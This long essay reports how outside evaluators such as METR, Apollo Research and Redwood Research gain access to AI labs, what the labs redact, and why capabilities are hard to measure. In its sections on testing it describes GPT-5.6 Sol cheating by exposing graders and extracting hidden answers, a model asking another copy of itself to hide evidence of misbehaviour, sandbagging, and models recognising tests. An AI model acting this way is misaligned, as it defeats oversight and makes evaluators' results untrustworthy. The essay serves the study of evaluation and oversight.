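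The chart with the essay showed outsiders several things they could previously only guess at. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads it as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. If so, OpenAI's progress in those years must have come mainly from work done after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason at length. Scores improve quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and an unreleased model is further ahead still. Pachocki attributes the speed-up in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though he says that AI contributed to the design of the most recent models. The chart also showed the size of OpenAI's internal lead on one measure, as Anthropic's chart had done for Anthropic on another.

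Safety researchers can use this information. If pretraining is improving again, models may gain abilities that nobody trained them to have and that developers' pre-release tests may not cover. The essay omitted how OpenAI achieved the improvement, how much computing power it took and what data it used, so competitors learned about OpenAI's progress but not how to reproduce it.

Outsiders can't check the figures, though, because OpenAI used a snapshot of its own internal code as the test text and doesn't sell most of the pretrained models it measured. Microsoft came closest when, with OpenAI's permission, it tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same text and got 0.819, about level with the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. That let Microsoft compare its model with OpenAI's, but it didn't confirm OpenAI's scores for its own models.

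Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies trends in AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text was small and that the company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change affects the score because the score is an average per token. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens and a model scores 0.8, while another splits it into 250 tokens and a model scores 0.96. The second score looks worse, but the total is 240 in both cases, so the two models predicted the file equally well. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens, which would remove the problem.

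Companies would still need a common text. Developers could train on it if it were public, as they can on public benchmarks, but keeping it secret would require outsiders to trust whoever holds it. Perhaps an independent body could keep the text and run the tests, but it would need access to pretrained models that companies rarely let anyone see.

Even a reliable perplexity score would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki lists as one weakness that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi asks how much of the leap in mathematics came from better prediction, since everything else about the models was improving too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. It also reports that Pachocki named neither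 a first limit nor a date for one. If two companies agreed to stop at the same score, one could still pull ahead by spending more on later training.

Anthropic may already have similar figures. Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information, strongly suspects that they are in the unredacted version of METR's report on the company. Several people have called on Anthropic to publish its scores, but thezvi explains that its stock-market listing makes this difficult. Companies that have just sold shares say little in public during a set quiet period, which for Anthropic runs until 14 December. A figure that was missing from its prospectus could also lead to lawsuits, and that risk will continue after the quiet period ends. The listing forced Anthropic to tell investors about a delayed training run, but it may also be keeping the company's pretraining figures private.

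## What outside evaluators admitted to the companies could see and say

If Calvin is right, METR has read Anthropic's pretraining figures and can't repeat them. In 2026, companies often let outside evaluators see a good deal of private material and then decided how much of it the evaluators could pass on.

METR is the easiest evaluator to follow because it publishes a dated list of its work and says which companies took part. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. According to METR's list, it tested open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. But it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased closed model, and a developer that dislikes one report could refuse to help with the next.

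### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR asked for more evidence than the drafts contained, and Anthropic provided it, partly in writing and partly in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Anthropic then cut some passages from the public version. METR, which had seen the cut passages, concluded that Anthropic's reasons for removing them were good enough on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly.

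METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. This conclusion relied heavily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey was little evidence either way, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. One person had not answered a question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", which made up 6 per cent of the answers to that question.

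METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had asked whether its models could take over research completely, but AI could become dangerous earlier, by greatly speeding up research while people still did part of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report, but its own tests had since found that the model could not do research in key fields. METR also mentioned that nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. This reason is weaker, because a company that had automated some of its research might not announce it.

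Readers of the February report could not have found most of these problems themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists three kinds of non-public evidence on which the report relied: the staff survey, Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability, and its internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. Anthropic summarised this evidence instead of including and redacting it, so the report had no redactions for METR to comment on, even though readers could not check the evidence. METR had seen some of the material through other projects but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

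In July METR (2026) tried to work out from public figures how much more Anthropic's researchers were getting done with AI. In the simplest version of the calculation,

researcher uplift = M^β

where M is the factor by which the output of code has grown, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code output has grown eightfold and coding used to take half their time, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. A more general formula, which allows for how easily code can substitute for other work, gave 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range drops to between 2.33 and 2.66. None of these figures includes any help that AI gives with work other than coding.

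METR warned that a line of new code may be worth less than a line of old code, for instance because AI writes wordier code, and said that Anthropic's internal data could settle part of the question. The calculation also applies to researchers, but a company needs other things too, and someone who writes code eight times as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run an experiment. METR had to look inside the company to learn how much faster the models themselves were improving.

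### Four companies at once

METR had already looked inside four companies, though more briefly, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May. In this pilot study, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could deliberately cause harm there. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary, the companies let METR test internal models and read the reasoning the models write out before answering. METR also reviewed non-public evidence on how each company controlled its agents.

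METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which of the non-public evidence METR could use in public. At the top of the public version, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it pointed out, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers learn much more from this than they would from a report with unexplained gaps, but they still have to take METR's word for it. The statement also covers only that month, so the report has no bearing on any stronger model a company may have given its staff on 17 March.

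A smaller exercise at OpenAI that summer had tighter conditions. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

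The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page account, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The public therefore learned of faults in the monitoring but could not judge how much had been left out. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

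### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began its longest study inside a company on 12 August, the day after the OpenAI pilot ended. It studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic until 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. The question matters because a company whose models greatly accelerate its own research might suddenly develop extreme and dangerous capabilities.

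thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it received. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, along with sample tasks. It gave METR historical data on gains in efficiency, both in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR also saw how much computing power Anthropic used for training in different areas, how many staff it had and which of them had contributed to particular advances, how much code they produced, and how much the company spent on running AI agents. It read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

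Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. A small team of outsiders could hardly have understood so much material in eleven weeks without such help, but the help also meant that METR often heard the company's interpretation of the data along with the data.

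The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive to share. METR described in detail the data it had seen, but Anthropic redacted that description, so the public has only the summary.

METR's main figure compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own capability index, rose in two periods:

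acceleration = yearly growth in AECI since October 2025 / yearly growth in AECI before October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

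Outsiders could already get a similar answer from Anthropic's published scores, since its estimated yearly pace from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was 1.86 times its estimated pace for the period before. With the scores of the unreleased models, METR could see whether the faster pace had continued after Mythos. thezvi acknowledges that outsiders who knew only the public models could reasonably believe that Mythos was a single jump and that nothing else had changed.

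The figure depends on the period METR chose for comparison, and there may be reasons why Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's text, lists this among the ways the estimate could be too high. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, the rate for the whole industry would have risen less. Epoch AI's index, which covers all the leading companies, has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, which fits that suggestion.

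METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates may have increased again in recent months, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects. Most of the project's members, but not all, came to believe that the pace of progress had about doubled. METR had expected such a speedup to be hard for any company, because research advances tend to get harder to find and much of the progress has come from adding computing power.

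### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thinks it came mostly from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but considers that number very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

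If Anthropic's research is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, then AI adds 0.72, and the pace without it would be almost 1.2 times the old one. Research at the company would therefore be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's ranges are so wide that the real figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier they had given half that figure for Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. It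 had been just as sceptical in May, when the survey pointed towards low risk.

METR's interviewees said that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few contributions on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no significant ones, but its view had changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its latest view.

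### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended heavily on that material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

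METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal for such an important question.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he justified them by saying that information about what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

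The roadmap argument is strong for details that a rival could copy, such as a more efficient training method, but weaker for evidence that only shows how large the effect of AI has been. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redacted passages were of each kind. They also can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's revenue, since the company has both motives for removing the same passage.

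The redacted evidence might not settle the matter even if everyone could read it. thezvi reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. This uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful, because other specialists might have interpreted the evidence differently. A second evaluator with the same access could at least have told the public whether it agreed with METR, without publishing any of Anthropic's methods.

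### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had published its own view of the acceleration three months earlier, in its 14 August risk report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the 186-page report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, partly because Anthropic's best tests of the relevant skills had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

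The report also had a private version. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026) reports that METR read both versions, along with other non-public data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Readers therefore know that the public report understated the acceleration, but not by how much, or what the private version contained about a factor of two.

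The public report may still have been literally correct on that point. METR's central figures for October imply that AI made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than twice. The doubling METR found is a different measure, which compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace and includes every cause. Timing also matters, since thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. But METR objected to the overall impression the report gave, and a carefully worded sentence about a factor of two doesn't address that.

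Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report setting out where the company thought it stood. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when it came out. Without METR's access to the private version, outsiders would have had no good reason to doubt the public one.

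### Evaluators inside Anthropic

McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying Anthropic had since become more open.

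Under these terms Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

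This redaction right is much narrower than the one Anthropic used in November, when it could remove anything that wasn't public. The efficiency of a training method, for example, is not obviously a detail of model architecture. METR's future reports could include some of the kinds of evidence missing from the November one if Anthropic keeps to these categories. If it interprets them broadly, little will change, although METR will be able to complain.

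Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test its models, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

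Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The daily work may be similar, but unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its own examiner.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

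Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is directly relevant to what Mills's sources said about models that hide their reasoning. Apollo will see some unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. But The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI can restrict access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, and the project had no known start date.

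Apollo's terms differ from METR's at Anthropic mainly in how its team can deal with employees:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | If staff without prior approval get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
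| What evaluators can say about it | They can dispute a redaction publicly | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo would need a document or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report this.

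In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the documents may be hard to find because none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that the evaluators could ask to speak to staff not already on the approved list.

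thezvi thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for letting them in, but that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's promise of access like an employee's. That seems right on the published terms. An employee can read colleagues' messages and talk to them without telling the company first. The programme could still teach the public something about OpenAI's training that no test of a released model would reveal, since Apollo and METR will work with training data and models from before release.

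Google and Meta gave METR access to their internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord on independent assessment in September. Neither step by itself puts a reviewer inside the company with an employee's access. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, so that companies could not refuse them.

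## Whether outsiders can still test the strongest models

Evaluators with access inside a company still need tests hard enough to measure the model's abilities. METR ran short of such tests in 2026, as did Anthropic's own staff. Outsiders also have to pay for long tests of expensive models, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

### How METR's time horizon ran out of hard tasks

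Of all the measurements that outsiders make, METR's time horizon probably gets the most attention. METR has only about 30 staff, but Wall Street investors study its chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It gives an AI model the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length:

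chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage. The model usually finishes the task several times faster than a person would.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it can't, because otherwise nothing fixes the upper end of the curve. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours,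 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra attributed the wide interval to this near-saturation and wrote that the human times for the longest tasks were often guesses.

In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview received an estimate of "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Running each of them six times gives 30 results, but these give less information than 30 separate tasks would, because a model often gets the same result every time it tries a task. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take about two hours and always failed on another third. Solving or failing one more long task could therefore change a strong model's estimate by many hours.

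The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that METR had run out of tasks only because it looks at 50 per cent success. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 per cent success at about 4 hours, and METR has plenty of tasks of that length. Marcus is right that METR can still use the old tasks to measure whether models are becoming more reliable, but it can't use them to test whether a model can handle a project that takes weeks, which matters more for judging whether it could take over research. METR adds that measuring at 99 per cent would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

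GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its answer. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The size of the time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

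| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

There is no clearly right way to score a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such runs avoids both errors, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks it most needed. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

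GPT-5.6 Sol was outside the range that METR's own test could measure. To judge how dangerous the model was, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research.

### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR can apparently measure the strongest models on sale again. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6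 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR may not be able to test the strongest models for much longer. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, so a model that manages one-week tasks now would be followed by one that manages ten-week tasks by November 2027. To test that model, METR would need even longer tasks and would need to know how long they take people. If an expert costs $100 an hour, one human attempt at a 400-hour task costs $40,000, and METR would want several attempts at each of many tasks.

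Estimating how long tasks take people is cheaper than measuring it, but less reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, a model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Outsiders can therefore trust METR's estimate of how fast models are improving more than its figure for any single model.

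The open-ended tasks should be harder to saturate. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the change but said much more work was needed. Computers can't check the answers to tasks like these, so METR's own staff have to mark them, and a small organisation has limited staff time.

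Developers have an advantage here because they can watch their models do ordinary work. From August to October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at under half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives October's success rate as 46 per cent for those tasks and 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in their favour, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

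Some of this difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a specialist who knows the project might need as little as a tenth of the time. That would still leave a factor of three or four, probably because real work is messier. Outsiders know about the difference only because OpenAI and Google chose to publish the data. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing anything as detailed.

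### What a thorough test costs

A time-horizon test requires about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but METR usually needs one to two weeks because its systems break, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR says it has no time horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the strongest models.

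AI companies supply METR with computing credits, so it doesn't pay the full price of its tests, but university researchers often do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models grows 3- to 18-fold each year. At that rate, a test that costs $1,000 this year would cost $9,000 to $324,000 in two years.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests in September 2026, on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, illustrate how far apart budgets can be. One budget was $300 per problem, while one run cost more than $220,000. A bigger budget lets a model reason for longer and try more often, and repeated attempts alone can make a weak-looking model look strong. If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then after n attempts

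chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the model succeeds once in 100 attempts and each attempt costs $30.

| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 1 per cent |
| 10 | $300 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | $3,000 | 63 per cent |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | Over 99 per cent |

An academic who spends $300 would probably report that the model can't solve the problem, while a developer that spends $30,000 would know that it can. In practice the difference would be smaller, because attempts are not fully independent and a model fails at some problems every time.

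Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof, run a program or confirm that an attack on a test network worked, so outsiders with small budgets underestimate models most in mathematics, programming and hacking. Generating 1,000 research plans is of little use without an easy way to pick the best one. A well-funded attacker might therefore find a dangerous hacking ability that an evaluator's modest test missed. If a model succeeds at a short hacking task once in 100 attempts, AISI's five attempts per task would reveal that ability only about 5 per cent of the time.

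### Computing power inside and outside the companies

OpenAI's figures for its own staff illustrate the difference in scale. In October 2026, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The September figures were $1,500 and $11,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

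At list prices, a university group with $50,000 for a project could match the model use of one median OpenAI researcher for three weeks, or of one of the heaviest users for two days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but its staff still get that much more use out of the models. OpenAI's figures cover only coding agents, so they can't be used to check Peter Wildeford's guess that companies use 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary customers.

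Independent institutes are somewhere in between. METR can run tests that most universities couldn't afford, but only while the companies keep supplying credits.

Public programmes help academics more with open-weight models than with closed ones. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and some credits from companies. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers can use such a machine to run or retrain an open-weight model, but not GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI has not released its weights. To use Astra, they have to buy access or ask OpenAI for it.

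Outsiders can't buy the access that some tests require. Fable 5 routes questions about hacking to an older model, so a hacking test run through an ordinary account would measure the older model instead. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version as well as the finished one.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Tests on a computer often look artificial, for instance because the files are unusually tidy or the scoring rule is obvious, and a model's training data may include descriptions of similar tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and was substantially aware of its situation.

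A test is less useful if the model recognises it, because evaluators want to know how the model will behave when nobody is testing it. The model might follow its instructions more carefully than usual during a safety test. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases the evaluator gets a reassuring result and has no reason to doubt it.

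Reading a model's reasoning can help outsiders test it. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review what the model wrote before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. In a separate study, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used one.

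Outsiders can read the raw reasoning of the strongest models only if the company lets them. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ordinary customers don't see. Without it, a university researcher can record what the model did in a test but can't check whether its reasoning included a statement that the situation was probably a test.

Even a model's raw reasoning may not show outsiders whether it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than its predecessor did. But Anthropic also reported evidence, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Zvi expects models to mention tests most when they are capable enough to notice them but not yet capable enough to keep quiet about it. Fewer mentions could therefore mean either that the model notices fewer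 tests or that it has stopped writing about them.

METR drew a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. OpenAI also avoided training the model on the content of its reasoning, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. However, in some incidents OpenAI had recorded, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if a later model seemed much better behaved, it might only have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators can't rule this out by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

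Developers' own tests are open to the same doubts, but developers can at least compare the results with records of how the model behaves in everyday work, as OpenAI did when its monitoring of internal use found incidents. Outsiders normally see only the incidents that a company reports.

### Where outside testing has improved

Evaluators no longer have to build everything themselves. AISI developed Inspect, a free, open-source framework for running AI tests, and in January 2026 METR moved its tests to Inspect from a system it had built in 2023. METR has since built Hawk, an open-source platform based on Inspect for running many agent tests at once. It also offers MALT, a collection of examples of models cheating or underperforming, which others can use to check whether their monitoring would catch such behaviour.

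METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so critics can test its methods. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician Fithian (2026), uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress on METR's chart look more impressive than it was.

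Other criticisms are harder to fix with better statistics. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's human sample is small and biased and that its tasks are unrealistic, for instance because none involve working with other people, a difference from real work that METR had itself listed. According to Metavert, researchers found in January 2026 that METR's tests sometimes penalised AI agents that had correctly followed instructions to aim for a stated score. METR has also corrected its own mistakes, including a modelling error in March that affected its measurements.

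Outsiders' tests also influence what the companies measure. Anthropic based AECI on Epoch AI's index, and both OpenAI and Google now publish success rates by length of task, much as METR does. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest time horizon, which gives them a reason to train for it but also lets outsiders and developers discuss progress in roughly the same terms. Outsiders can still test important models promptly. METR's list includes an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released it.

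On the question of how much AI speeds up work, an outside experiment was more informative than a developer's own evidence. According to *wunan's shortform*, Anthropic reported in a system card that all its tests of a model's ability to do AI research were close to saturation, and that the heaviest users among its staff thought AI had roughly doubled their output. METR had already run a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers could use AI on some of their tasks and not on others. The programmers believed AI was speeding them up, but they took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use it. The tools dated from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about today's models, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust staff surveys.

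## What governments are told, by law and by agreement

Evaluators learn what a company agrees to show them, but governments can require disclosure by law, as the European Union, California and New York have done for frontier AI. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with companies. Under both systems, companies send much of the information in confidence, so officials can learn a good deal while the public learns very little.

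### The EU's AI Act

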